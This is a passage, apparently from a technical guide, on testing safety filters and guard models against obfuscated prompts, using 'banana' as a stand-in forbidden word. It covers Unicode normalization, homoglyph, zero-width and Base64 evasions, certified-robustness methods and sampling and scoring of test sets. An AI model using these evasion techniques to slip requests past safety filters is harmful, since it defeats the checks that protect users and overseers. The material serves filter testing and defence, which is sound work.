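Unicode Standard Annex #15 defines normalization forms. NFC gives equivalent sequences, such as the two ways of encoding "î", a single representation. NFKC also replaces compatibility variants, which are special versions of ordinary characters. For example, it turns "ｂａｎａｎａ", written in the wide Latin letters of East Asian fonts, into "banana". It leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because that is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin "a".

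In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what these steps remove in 40 language varieties. They studied watermarks hidden in text using look-alike and invisible characters, but a filter's operator also needs to know which substitutions survive cleaning. NFKC removed 96% of the compatibility pairs and left 93% of the pairs from different scripts. It missed some compatibility variants because the researchers' software used Unicode 14.0 data, while the characters came from version 17.0. An operator should therefore record the Unicode version along with the rules.

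NFKC also sorts the accents on a letter into a fixed order. No transducer can sort arbitrarily many accents, so an exact model of NFKC has to limit the number of accents per letter.

Unicode Technical Standard #39 covers look-alikes from different scripts. It maps each character on a list of confusables to a representative, which turns a string into its skeleton. Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton, so "banana" is confusable with its version containing a Cyrillic letter. A skeleton is only for comparison and may not be readable. The list maps "m" to "rn", so the skeleton of "muffin" is "rnuffin". If an operator converts prompts to skeletons but forgets to convert the word list, the filter will never block "muffin", even spelled normally. This mistake is visible in the miss formula because M contains the seed itself.

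Nemecek and colleagues note that the confusables list is hand-compiled and sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts. When they combined skeletons with folding of compatibility variants and spaces, they erased the watermark in every language. However, they had taken their substitute characters from the same Unicode data, so they did not test look-alikes that the data omits.

Both mappings can damage ordinary text. NFKC turns "2½ cups" into "21⁄2 cups". A table that replaces Cyrillic letters with their Latin lookalikes turns "сахар", the Russian word for sugar, into "caxap". To protect Russian text, the normalizer can replace letters only in words that mix scripts. It would still correct "bаnana", but it would miss "cocoa", which can be written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

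### The order of steps and repeated decoding

A normalizer with the right steps in the wrong order can still fail. Suppose it first replaces Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes and then applies NFKC. If a prompt spells "banana" with a mathematical bold alpha in place of the first "a", the first step misses it because the look-alike table has no entry for that character. NFKC then turns it into an ordinary Greek alpha, which is in the table, but the replacement step has already run. The filter receives "bαnana" and finds no match.

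Running this normalizer a second time fixes the word, so the normalizer is not idempotent. An idempotent normalizer gives the same result whether it runs once or twice:

N(N(x)) = N(x) for every string x

NFKC is idempotent by itself, but a chain that includes it may not be. If the chain is a transducer N with one output per input, a program can test it for idempotence by checking whether applying N twice is equivalent to applying it once. When the test fails, it is often because a step should come earlier in the chain.

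Decoding has to come before steps that change letters. Lowercasing "YmFuYW5h", the Base64 form of "banana", gives "ymfuyw5h", which no longer decodes to it. A workable order is to delete invisible characters, decode, delete any invisible characters in the decoded text, apply NFKC, replace look-alikes, and finally map digits and remove separators.

The operator also has to decide how many times to decode. Two layers of Base64 turn "banana" into "WW1GdVlXNWg=". One round of decoding produces "YmFuYW5h", which the filter does not flag. Decoding every string that fits the format would also garble many ordinary words. For example, "cake" is valid Base64 for three bytes that do not form readable text. The normalizer should therefore keep a decoded version only if it is readable.

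The normalizer also needs a maximum number of layers, which should be at least as high as the specification's. The filter can check the text after each layer and send for review anything that can still be decoded at the limit.

### Two tests with and without normalization

Operators can also put a normalizer in front of a trained classifier. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) put one in front of a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters. The classifier gives each prompt separate verdicts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The normalizer replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, removes spaces inserted between letters, shortens runs of repeated characters and changes digits substituted for letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

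The researchers altered 520 prompts in six ways. They measured the average F1 score across the five categories and the share of verdicts that differed from those on the unaltered prompts. The average F1 score on the unaltered prompts was 0.496.

| Alteration | F1 without normalizer | F1 with normalizer | Changed verdicts without | Changed verdicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
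| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Removed accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Mean | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

On average, the normalizer recovered about three quarters of the lost F1 score without retraining. It recovered only about half when several alterations were combined, so testing only single alterations would overstate its performance. Górski and colleagues chose not to restore accents because removing them loses information. For example, the Polish word "sąd" (court) becomes "sad" (orchard) without its accent.

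The researchers describe the test as a partly closed loop because the normalizer reverses alterations they generated themselves, and the classifier had seen three of the six kinds in training. The prompts also included almost no safe text, so the test can't measure how many harmless messages the classifier would flag because of the normalizer.

Shill and Nandi (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, though they tested nine detectors of AI-generated text rather than safety filters. Their normalizer deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alike characters and then applies NFKC. After normalization, 97% of the documents with inserted zero-width characters matched the originals byte for byte, and all nine detectors returned to their original detection rates on the documents with these insertions. For look-alikes, detection recovered to between 86% and 104%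 of its original level.

Cleaning also reduced errors on harmless text. One detector flagged 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-generated after the researchers inserted zero-width characters into them. After cleaning, it flagged 1.0%, about the same as for unaltered text.

The size of the look-alike table made a large difference. Shill and Nandi compared their own table of 47 pairs with the full Unicode list, which has 1,861 mappings to ASCII characters:

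| Text collection | Table | Substituted characters restored | Unaltered documents changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 pairs | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | Full list | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 pairs | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | Full list | 98.0% | 2.0% |

With the full list, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more unaltered human text, while the short table caused no increase. The short table covers the substitutions in RAID, but it missed more than a third of the substituted characters in DetectRL. An operator who copies it would get few unwanted changes but could not be sure that it covers the look-alikes in their own traffic. Safety filters may also respond differently from AI-text detectors, many of which depend on how probable each token is.

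### Trying every variant on a learned filter

The miss formula needs an automaton for the blocked language, and a neural network doesn't provide one. If V is small, the tester can instead send every variant to the filter. At 50 milliseconds per prompt, the 13,122 forms of "banana" take about eleven minutes. For a thousand seeds with equally large sets, the same test takes more than a week.

Zhang and colleagues, whose notation for transformations appeared earlier, define a strict score for such a test. For n seeds xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the exhaustive accuracy of a classifier F is

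(1/n) · Σᵢ 1[F(z) = yᵢ for every z in S(xᵢ)]

A seed counts as correct only if the filter labels every variant correctly. A filter that blocks 13,121 variants of "banana" and misses one therefore scores zero on that seed, even though it blocks more than 99.99% of the variants.

A targeted search for failures is faster than trying every variant but can miss some. One test used film reviews altered by one swap of neighbouring letters and one substitution. An ordinary classifier was 77.0% accurate on the unaltered text. A search guided by the classifier's gradients, which estimate how changes in the input affect the error, lowered accuracy to 36.5%, and trying every variant lowered it to 23.0%.

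In their tests on news articles, the researchers altered only the first 30 or 35 characters of each text to keep the number of variants manageable. Even with this limit, four deletions and two substitutions can produce 7,499,469 variants of one text.

### Interval bounds and A3T

An interval bound can cover many variants in one calculation. Suppose a toy filter represents "a" as 1, "@" as 0.8 and "4" as 0.6. It adds the numbers at the three a-positions in "banana", subtracts 1.5 and blocks the word if the result is positive. Each position has a value between 0.6 and 1, so the score must be between 3 × 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.3 and 3 × 1 − 1.5 = 1.5. The lower bound is positive, so the filter blocks all 27 variants.

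In a real network, the program repeats this calculation layer by layer. It keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every number. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b, the new bounds are

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the lower and upper bounds. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, in which case the program does the same to both bounds.

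The bounds can be too loose to prove a true statement. Suppose the toy filter subtracts 2 instead of 1.5, and the specification allows only one substitution. The lowest real score is 1 + 1 + 0.6 − 2 = 0.6, so the filter blocks every variant. But the intervals also allow all three positions to have the value 0.6, which gives a score of −0.2, so the proof fails.

Zhang and colleagues use interval bounds for training. Their method, A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training), divides a specification into two parts. It searches for the worst insertions, deletions and swaps, then puts intervals around the possible substitutions. Training reduces the classifier's error on this estimate of the worst case. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy followed by exhaustive accuracy, both in percent:

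| Text and permitted alterations | Ordinary training | Search only | A3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2 swaps and 2 substitutions | 87.5 / 60.1 | 86.6 / 84.9 | 86.9 / 86.8 |
| News, 2 deletions and 2 substitutions | 87.5 / 62.5 | 85.8 / 82.7 | 87.6 / 86.2 |
| News, 2 insertions and 2 substitutions | 87.5 / 59.0 | 86.8 / 82.6 | 87.9 / 86.5 |
| Film reviews, 1 insertion and 1 substitution | 77.0 / 24.4 | 76.1 / 33.4 | 71.6 / 55.2 |

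On news, most of the gain came from training on the altered texts the search found, and intervals added a few points. On film reviews, A3T more than doubled exhaustive accuracy compared with ordinary training but lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 5.4 points. Using intervals alone worked much worse for the reviews. With one swap and one substitution allowed, accuracy on unaltered text fell to 58.8%.

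The researchers measured these exhaustive accuracies by trying every variant, so the figures for news articles cover only alterations near the beginning. Substituted characters came from neighbouring keys on the keyboard. The classifiers sorted news by topic and judged film reviews, and they were trained on the same kinds of alteration as in the test. The next section explains how to test a filter on kinds it has not seen.

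### Certificates from random deletion

A certificate proves that a classifier's verdict stays the same over a whole set of variants, without testing each one. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) obtains certificates by making many copies of a text, deleting each word in a copy with probability p, classifying what remains of each copy and taking a vote.

If someone replaces r words, the probability that a random copy contains none of the replacements is pʳ. Such copies produce the same votes as before. The replacements can therefore lower the winner's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ and raise the runner-up's share by at most the same amount. The verdict can't change as long as the winner's original lead is greater than 2(1 − pʳ). Huang and colleagues show that replacement is the worst case, so the same bound covers insertions and deletions too. If μ₁ is a lower bound on the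 winner's share and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the certified radius is

r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2)⌋

With p = 0.9, μ₁ = 0.98 and μ₂ = 0.02, the expression in the large brackets is 0.52 and its logarithm to base 0.9 is about 6.2, so no six word edits can change the verdict. Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of only 6 at this deletion rate.

The tests used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, as the underlying classifier:

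| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

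The researchers used 1,000 random copies for each prediction and 4,000 to estimate the radius. Because the vote shares are estimates, each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

In these tests, an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a whole word. Replacing "banana" with "b4n4n4" is one edit, however many characters change. Replacing it with "b a n a n a" takes six edits, one replacement and five insertions, because the spaces split it into six words.

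Certificates that cover every possible replacement work poorly for short prompts in which one word determines the verdict. At a deletion rate of 90%, only one in ten copies of "Give me a recipe for banana bread" still contains "banana", so nearly all the votes come from fragments that the filter should allow. If the system did certify a block with radius 1, the certificate would prove that the filter also wrongly blocks "Give me a recipe for lemon bread".

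### Certificates from a limit on sensitivity

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify edits to single characters with a method called LipsLev. It limits how far one edit can move the classifier's scores. Let g(x) be the margin, or the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. The method finds a number G, known as a Lipschitz constant, for which

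|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

where d is edit distance. If the margin is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits can reduce the margin to no less than 0.6, so the prediction stays the same. The certified radius is g(x)/G rounded down, using the class that gives the smallest result.

The method finds G by multiplying separate limits for the character representations, each layer and the final scores. The product can be too large to certify anything, so the researchers divide each layer by its own limit during training. This keeps G at 1 or below but restricts what the classifier can learn. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, one version reached 87.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 66.6% with the limits, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer.

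The next table shows the version with the best verified accuracy at distance 2 for each dataset. Verified accuracy is the share of texts with both a correct prediction and a certificate. The researchers also tried every string within one edit, which gives the true accuracy at distance 1.

| Dataset | Unaltered text | True, distance 1 | Verified, distance 1 | Verified, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
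| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 69.57% | 61.00% | 28.73% | 6.80% |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

On AG-News, the classifier stayed correct under any one edit for 62.07% of the texts, but LipsLev could prove this for only 38.80%. With up to two edits, LipsLev could prove it for 13.93%, and the researchers' strongest attack left 46.47% classified correctly, so the true share of texts that withstand any two edits is between those figures.

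LipsLev's main advantage is speed. An AG-News text can have up to 85,686 strings within one edit, and trying them all took 29 seconds per text on average, while LipsLev took less than a hundredth of a second. Its certificates are also free of sampling error, unlike CERT-ED's. The texts it certified were longer on average than those it did not, which is a bad sign for filters that mostly receive short prompts.

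### What this means for guard models

None of these three studies certified a guard model. LipsLev was tested on classifiers with a single convolutional layer, which processes short runs of characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why their method does not yet extend to transformers: one edit can change several tokens, transformers that read single characters do badly on some tasks, and a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

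Random deletion has no such restriction, because it uses only the underlying classifier's verdicts. An operator could apply it to a guard model after training the model to classify fragments, though the problem with short prompts would remain. With the sample sizes Huang and colleagues used, one prediction and its certificate also require 5,000 runs of the model. If each run takes 50 milliseconds and they run one after another, that takes more than four minutes per prompt.

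For reversible alterations, a normalizer allows a proof that takes much less computation. The normalizer N that maps @ and 4 to a, maps 8 to b, and deletes dots and hyphens turns all 13,122 variants into "banana". A program can confirm this by applying N to every variant in V. Any deterministic guard model that reads only the normalized text must then give every variant the same verdict, so the tester only has to send it "banana" to check that verdict. The proof does not cover misspellings such as "bananna", which no fixed rule can reliably undo, so the tester has to run those variants through the model.

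## Selecting test cases when the set is too large

A tester can send all 13,122 forms of "banana" to a guard model in about eleven minutes, but the 20 billion variants that Zhang and colleagues counted for one 300-character text are too many to send. With a set that large, the tester has to pick a few hundred variants, and what a clean result shows depends on how they pick them. The examples below use the set of 13,122 because it is small enough to check by hand.

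### Drawing uniformly from an automaton

A uniform sample gives every string in the set the same chance of selection. Starting at the automaton's start state and choosing an outgoing arc (transition) at random at each state until the end gives a skewed sample for "banana". Two thirds of the strings in the set have a separator after the "b", but this method puts one there with probability 2/5, because three of the five arcs leaving that state are for forms of "a" and two are for separators.

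The method draws plain "banana" with probability 1/2,250 and each string with separators in all five gaps with probability 1/60,750. If a filter misses only the 1,728 strings with five separators, its true miss rate is 13.2%, but the method's estimate averages 2.8%.

To correct the skew, a program counts the paths from each state to the end. It starts at the final state, which has one path, and works backwards. For each earlier state, it takes the count of the state each outgoing arc leads to and adds these counts together.

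| Letters read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths if the last symbol was a letter | 13,122 | 6,561 | 729 | 243 | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| Paths if the last symbol was a separator | – | 2,187 | 243 | 81 | 9 | 3 | – |

The program then chooses each arc with a probability equal to the next state's count divided by the current state's count. After the "b", each form of "a" has probability 729/6,561 = 1/9 and each separator has probability 2,187/6,561 = 1/3. When these fractions are multiplied along a path, each numerator cancels the next denominator, so every string has probability 1/13,122.

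*Control Improvisation* (2017) proves that this works for any deterministic automaton with a finite language. "Deterministic" means each state has at most one next state for each symbol. Without this condition, a string with two paths, such as "b-anana" in the earlier pattern with two optional hyphens, can come up twice as often as it should.

If the automaton has loops, the program needs a separate count for each combination of state and number of remaining steps, not just one per state. *On Uniformly Sampling Traces of a Transition System (Extended Version)* (Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi, 2020) describes a four-state circuit with seven possible runs of four steps. When a fair coin decides each step, some runs are four times as likely as others, and no fixed bias at each state makes all seven equally likely. The distortion is larger in an example from *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces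 in Very Large Models* (RaST group, 2006), where random choices give one run a probability of 0.5 and another about 0.03, when both should have 0.1.

### Uniform, stratified and usage-weighted samples

A uniform sample contains mostly heavily altered strings because the set does. In a sample of 300, about 237 strings have three or more separators, and only one or two have none. There is a 29% chance that the sample contains no strings without separators, so it can easily omit every simple variant such as "b4nana".

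To take a stratified sample, the tester divides the set into groups and draws from each. They could run all 54 strings without separators and 50 strings from each of the other five groups, 304 in total. To estimate the miss rate for the whole set, they multiply each group's miss rate by its share of the set and add the results. If the filter misses 27 of the 54 strings without separators and no others in the sample, the unweighted rate is 27/304, or 8.9%, while the weighted estimate is 0.2%. The tester should also report each group's rate separately, because the 0.2% estimate doesn't show that the filter misses half of the lightly altered variants.

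Testers can also group strings by the arcs they use in the automaton. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes a method that picks an arc and then draws uniformly from the paths that use it. This helps when one rule produces far fewer strings than another. In the combined set of 13,454 strings from the regular expression and edit distance, only six come from deleting a letter, so a uniform sample would include one about every 2,200 draws. In a small example from *An Approximation-based Approach for the Random Exploration of Large Models* (2018), a uniform sampler needs four draws on average to reach one particular state, while a sampler biased towards rare states covers all of them in fewer than three.

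A usage-weighted sample imitates real traffic. Every arc has a weight, and the weight of a string is the product of the weights on its path. Chakraborty and colleagues draw each path with a probability proportional to its weight, so the program adds up path weights instead of counting paths. If a tester gives unaltered choices a weight of 1, each changed letter 0.1, and each dot or hyphen 0.05, strings with three or more separators make up 0.7% of draws instead of 79%.

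Multiplying the weights treats each choice as independent, which is often wrong. Someone who puts a hyphen in one gap usually puts one in every gap, but with these weights "b-a-n-a-n-a" comes up only about once in ten million draws. The tester can add states that record whether the string already contains a hyphen, and give the next hyphen a higher weight if it does.

| Sample | What it estimates | Main weakness |
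|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Share of the specified strings that the filter misses | Mostly heavily altered strings |
| Stratified | Miss rate in each group | Few tests per group, so less certainty about each |
| Usage-weighted | Share of expected altered traffic that the filter misses | Only as good as the weights |

### Covering every pair of settings

Some filters handle digits and hyphens separately but fail when a string contains both. Combinatorial testing looks for such failures without trying every combination. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a covering array as a set of tests that includes every valid combination of a chosen number of settings at least once. If the chosen number is two, the tests include every valid pair.

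Suppose a tester has four kinds of alteration with three settings each, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Nine tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Letter "a" | Separators | Case | Typing error | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | None | Lower | None | banana |
| 2 | a | Dots | Upper | Extra n | B.A.N.A.N.N.A |
| 3 | a | Hyphens | Alternating | Missing a | B-n-A-n-A |
| 4 | @ | None | Upper | Missing a | BN@N@ |
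| 5 | @ | Dots | Alternating | None | B.@.N.@.N.@ |
| 6 | @ | Hyphens | Lower | Extra n | b-@-n-@-n-n-@ |
| 7 | 4 | None | Alternating | Extra n | B4N4Nn4 |
| 8 | 4 | Dots | Lower | Missing a | b.n.4.n.4 |
| 9 | 4 | Hyphens | Upper | None | B-4-N-4-N-4 |

There are six ways to choose two kinds of alteration, and each choice has nine pairs of settings, which gives 54 pairs. The array contains each pair exactly once, whereas nine random picks from the 81 combinations would cover about 65% of them on average. However, the array contains only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings. If a filter fails only on one specific combination of three, there is a one in three chance that the array includes it.

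Apart from "banana" itself, every row combines three alterations. If the filter misses test 5, the tester can't tell whether the "@", the dots, the alternating case or some combination is responsible. The array doesn't include any variants with a single alteration, such as "b@n@n@". Adding all eight brings the total to 17 tests and makes failures much easier to trace.

### Whether coverage predicts failures

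Covering combinations of values is a good way to find faults in ordinary software. Qin and colleagues cite analyses of fault reports in which tests of every pair of values could detect over 70% of faults, and tests of every combination of three about 90%. In their own study of 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects, the share of value combinations that a suite covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

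Learned models are less predictable because they contain no explicit branch for each setting. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They altered the image in five ways, such as blurring, and the question in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations on each of 1,500 questions, so they could calculate what any smaller selection would have found.

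They looked at questions that a model answered correctly before any alteration and under every single alteration, but got wrong under at least one combination. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each method found with 25 combinations per question:

| Selection | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 45.7 | 40.3 | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| Covering array for pairs (average of 64) | 51.3 | 55.4 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
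| Strongest alterations first | 60.7 | 67.5 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 65.9 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 80.2 |

Covering arrays did better than uniform draws, but even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer failures than testing the strongest alterations first. The order learned from past failures clearly beat strongest-first for every model except BLIP-2, which had the fewest questions to compare.

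These models were answering questions rather than judging safety, so the percentages may not carry over to filters. An operator who keeps complete results for one version of a filter can still copy the approach by using them to decide what to test first on the next version. The failure rate among the selected strings isn't an estimate of the overall miss rate, because the tester chose the strings most likely to fail.

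Another option is to predict the results of untested combinations. If a filter blocks 90% of variants with one alteration, 80% with another and 70% with a third, and the effects are independent, it should block 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of variants with all three. Effects are often not independent, so Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, trained a second model on the results for one and two alterations. It predicted average accuracy for three and four with an error below 7%, and needed 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model. Such predictions can help testers find weak combinations, but errors of that size are too large to confirm that a filter misses less than 1% of variants.

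### What a clean result means

If the filter blocks all 300 variants in a uniform sample, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This is the same calculation used earlier for label checks, and dividing 3 by the number of draws approximates the bound. The filter could still miss up to about 130 of the 13,122 strings.

| Clean draws | Upper limit on the miss rate | Possible misses among 13,122 | Possible misses among 20 billion |
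|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 387 | 598 million |
| 300 | 0.99% | 130 | 201 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 39 | 61 million |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 13 | 20 million |

The calculation applies only if the draws are uniform and independent and the tester fixes their number in advance. It does not apply to a covering array or to a selection that starts with the strongest alterations. The limit also holds only for the set the tester drew from, so a limit calculated from 300 forms of "banana" does not apply to forms of "papaya".

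Variants of one seed tend to pass or fail together, so testing ten variants of each of 30 seeds doesn't count as 300 independent draws. For the two Qwen models, Wan and Wang found that 20–22% of the questions that had passed every single-alteration test failed under two or more combinations, compared with about 4–5% if the failures had been spread evenly. To get a limit for a whole collection of seeds, the tester can draw a new seed at random for each variant.

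The average miss rate also understates the risk from an adversary who can keep trying and needs only one miss. If the filter misses 1% of variants, 300 random attempts have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. An adversary who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. Wan and Wang tested combinations of alterations on questions that had passed every single-alteration test. The Qwen models failed on only 0.4–0.5% of the combinations, but 26–29% of the questions had at least one combination that caused a failure.

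A tester should report the share of seeds with at least one miss alongside the average. A sample can show that a seed has a miss, but ruling out misses takes an exhaustive test or a proof, such as a certificate.

### Keeping some transformations out of development

A result with no misses is also less informative if the developer knew which alterations to expect. A developer who can see the test set can keep adding rules until the normalizer catches everything in it, but an alteration outside the set may still get through. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that a normalizer handled every encoding its designers had anticipated but failed on a held-out one. The tester should therefore withhold some transformations from everyone who trains the filter or designs its normalizer.

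Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, used partly different transformations for training and testing. They present a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters for Russian and English. Eight transformations appeared in training and eight in the test, and five were in both. On requests in Russian, the results were:

| Transformation | In training? | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
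|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Transliteration into Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All lowercase | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewrite | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The average miss rate was 11.3% for the five transformations also used in training and 14.1% for the three new ones. This small difference is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar alterations, because two of the new transformations only change case, and the model had already seen random capitals in training. The third rewrites the request, so it isn't a string rule. The test left out the other three training transformations, which replace letters with digits, insert zero-width characters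 and use sound-alike spellings.

The wrong-layout transformation, which imitates typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, provides better evidence. In an earlier series of models, removing it from training raised the miss rate on prompts altered this way from 35.7% to 62.6%. At another stage, the training and test versions of the transformation handled a few Cyrillic letters differently, and the model missed 67.5% of the altered harmful requests. After the researchers aligned the two versions and rebalanced the training data, the rate fell to 12.5%. Other parts of the model had also changed, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference.

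Holding out one rule from a familiar family is a weak test, because a filter trained on "4" for "a" has probably learned something about "3" for "e". It is better to withhold a whole family, such as look-alike characters. Once developers have seen the failures and fixed them, the family is no longer held out, and the next test needs a different one.

The tester should also hold out seeds, separating them before altering any prompts. Oblakov and colleagues searched for test prompts that overlapped with their training data, but their method could not detect overlap hidden by translation or alteration. Their model caught 99.9% of the attacks in a Russian test set, but at least 27.1% of that set overlapped with the training data, so they do not treat the 99.9% as an independent estimate. Holding out both seeds and transformations lets the tester compare known and new transformations on known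 and new seeds.

They also reserved one test set before development and ran the finished model on it once. The model flagged 56.3% of the safe replies there, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% in two sets they had used during development. The reserved replies were mostly role-play, which may explain much of the difference, but the results on the development sets had not indicated that the rate could be so high.

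### The test record

Another auditor should be able to repeat the test and get the same strings and, as far as the filter allows, the same verdicts. The record needs to contain:

- **The specification:** the alphabet, every rule and substitution table, the order of the steps, any excluded strings, and the total number of variants.
- **The seeds:** their full text, the correct verdict for each, and the version of the policy that determines it.
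- **The selection method:** uniform, stratified, weighted or a covering array, with the group sizes, the weights or the array itself, and the number of tests fixed beforehand.
- **The random choices:** the software version and the generator's starting value, even if the tester uses a library with repeatable settings.
- **The exact strings:** saved as code points or bytes, because copying text can remove invisible characters. The record should also give the number of distinct strings. Some of Wan and Wang's random edits changed nothing, so their 661,500 inputs per model included only 384,069 different ones.
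- **The filter and its settings:** the model version, instructions, decision threshold, normalizer, length limit and serving software. When Oblakov and colleagues ran the same model on the same 2,756 altered harmful requests in two test programs, it missed 354 in one and 339 in the other.
- **Every result:** including errors, timeouts and answers without a usable verdict. In one of their comparisons, a guard model gave no usable verdict on 421 of 1,709 prompts, and the published score left those prompts out.
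- **Repeated runs:** when Wan and Wang reran the Qwen models' failures, about 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of the matched passes became failures.
- **What the developers had seen:** which seeds and transformations they used in training or normalizer design, and how often they had already run this test.

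## Scoring the results

To judge a filter, the tester has to measure both the share of forbidden variants it blocks and how it handles harmless text put through the same transformations. The harmless part of the test is called the benign arm. Without it, a filter that blocks every message containing a Cyrillic letter looks as good as one that recognizes "bаnana" despite the Cyrillic letter, because both score 100% on that variant.

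### Four measures from one table

Suppose a tester has 20 forbidden prompts, such as "Give me a recipe for banana bread", and 20 harmless ones, such as "Give me a recipe for lemon bread". The filter judges each prompt twice, first in plain text and then with look-alike letters. The results below are invented.

| Verdict on plain text, then on altered text | Forbidden prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
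| Block, then block | 15 | 1 |
| Block, then allow | 3 | 1 |
| Allow, then block | 1 | 9 |
| Allow, then allow | 1 | 9 |

The miss rate is the share of forbidden prompts that the filter allows, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks. The verdict-flip rate is the share of all prompts whose verdict changes after the transformation. This rate should be zero if the transformation is label-preserving. The harm gap is the block rate on forbidden prompts minus the block rate on harmless ones.

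| Measure | Plain text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | (1 + 1) / 20 = 10% | (3 + 1) / 20 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | (1 + 1) / 20 = 10% | (1 + 9) / 20 = 50% |
| Harm gap | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Verdict-flip rate | – | (3 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 40 = 35% |

For a filter with only two verdicts, the harm gap equals one minus the miss rate minus the false-positive rate. A gap of 0.30 could also come from a filter that blocks 30% of forbidden prompts and no harmless ones, so the tester should publish both rates along with the gap.

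The verdict-flip rate has different weaknesses. It counts a corrected mistake as a flip, as happened here with the one forbidden prompt that the filter caught only after the alteration. Some models also change their verdict when given the same prompt again, so the tester should run the plain prompts twice and report the flip rate between those runs for comparison.

### Testing a filter and testing an assistant

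A standalone filter returns a verdict, which the tester compares with the correct one. When the system being tested is an assistant, a person or another model has to classify its response as a refusal, an answer or neither.

A filter misses whenever it allows a forbidden prompt, even if the assistant doesn't understand the prompt. Allowing "Give me a recipe for cbobob bread" is a miss even if the assistant replies that it has never heard of cbobob. Suppose a tester sends 100 forbidden prompts in this cipher and the filter allows 40. The assistant answers 5 of those with a recipe, refuses 10 and misunderstands 25. The filter's miss rate is 40%, but only 5% of the prompts produced a recipe. With the same filter and an assistant that can undo the cipher, up to 25 more prompts could produce a recipe.

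A low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that the filter or the assistant's own refusals work, because an assistant also can't fulfil a request it can't read.

### A benign arm and a template control

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the refusals of four open-weight assistants, each with seven or eight billion parameters, distinguish harmful from harmless requests without a separate filter. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection that pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The researchers replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and put each altered request in a template, a fixed sentence stating that the request is encoded. A language model then judged whether each response was a refusal.

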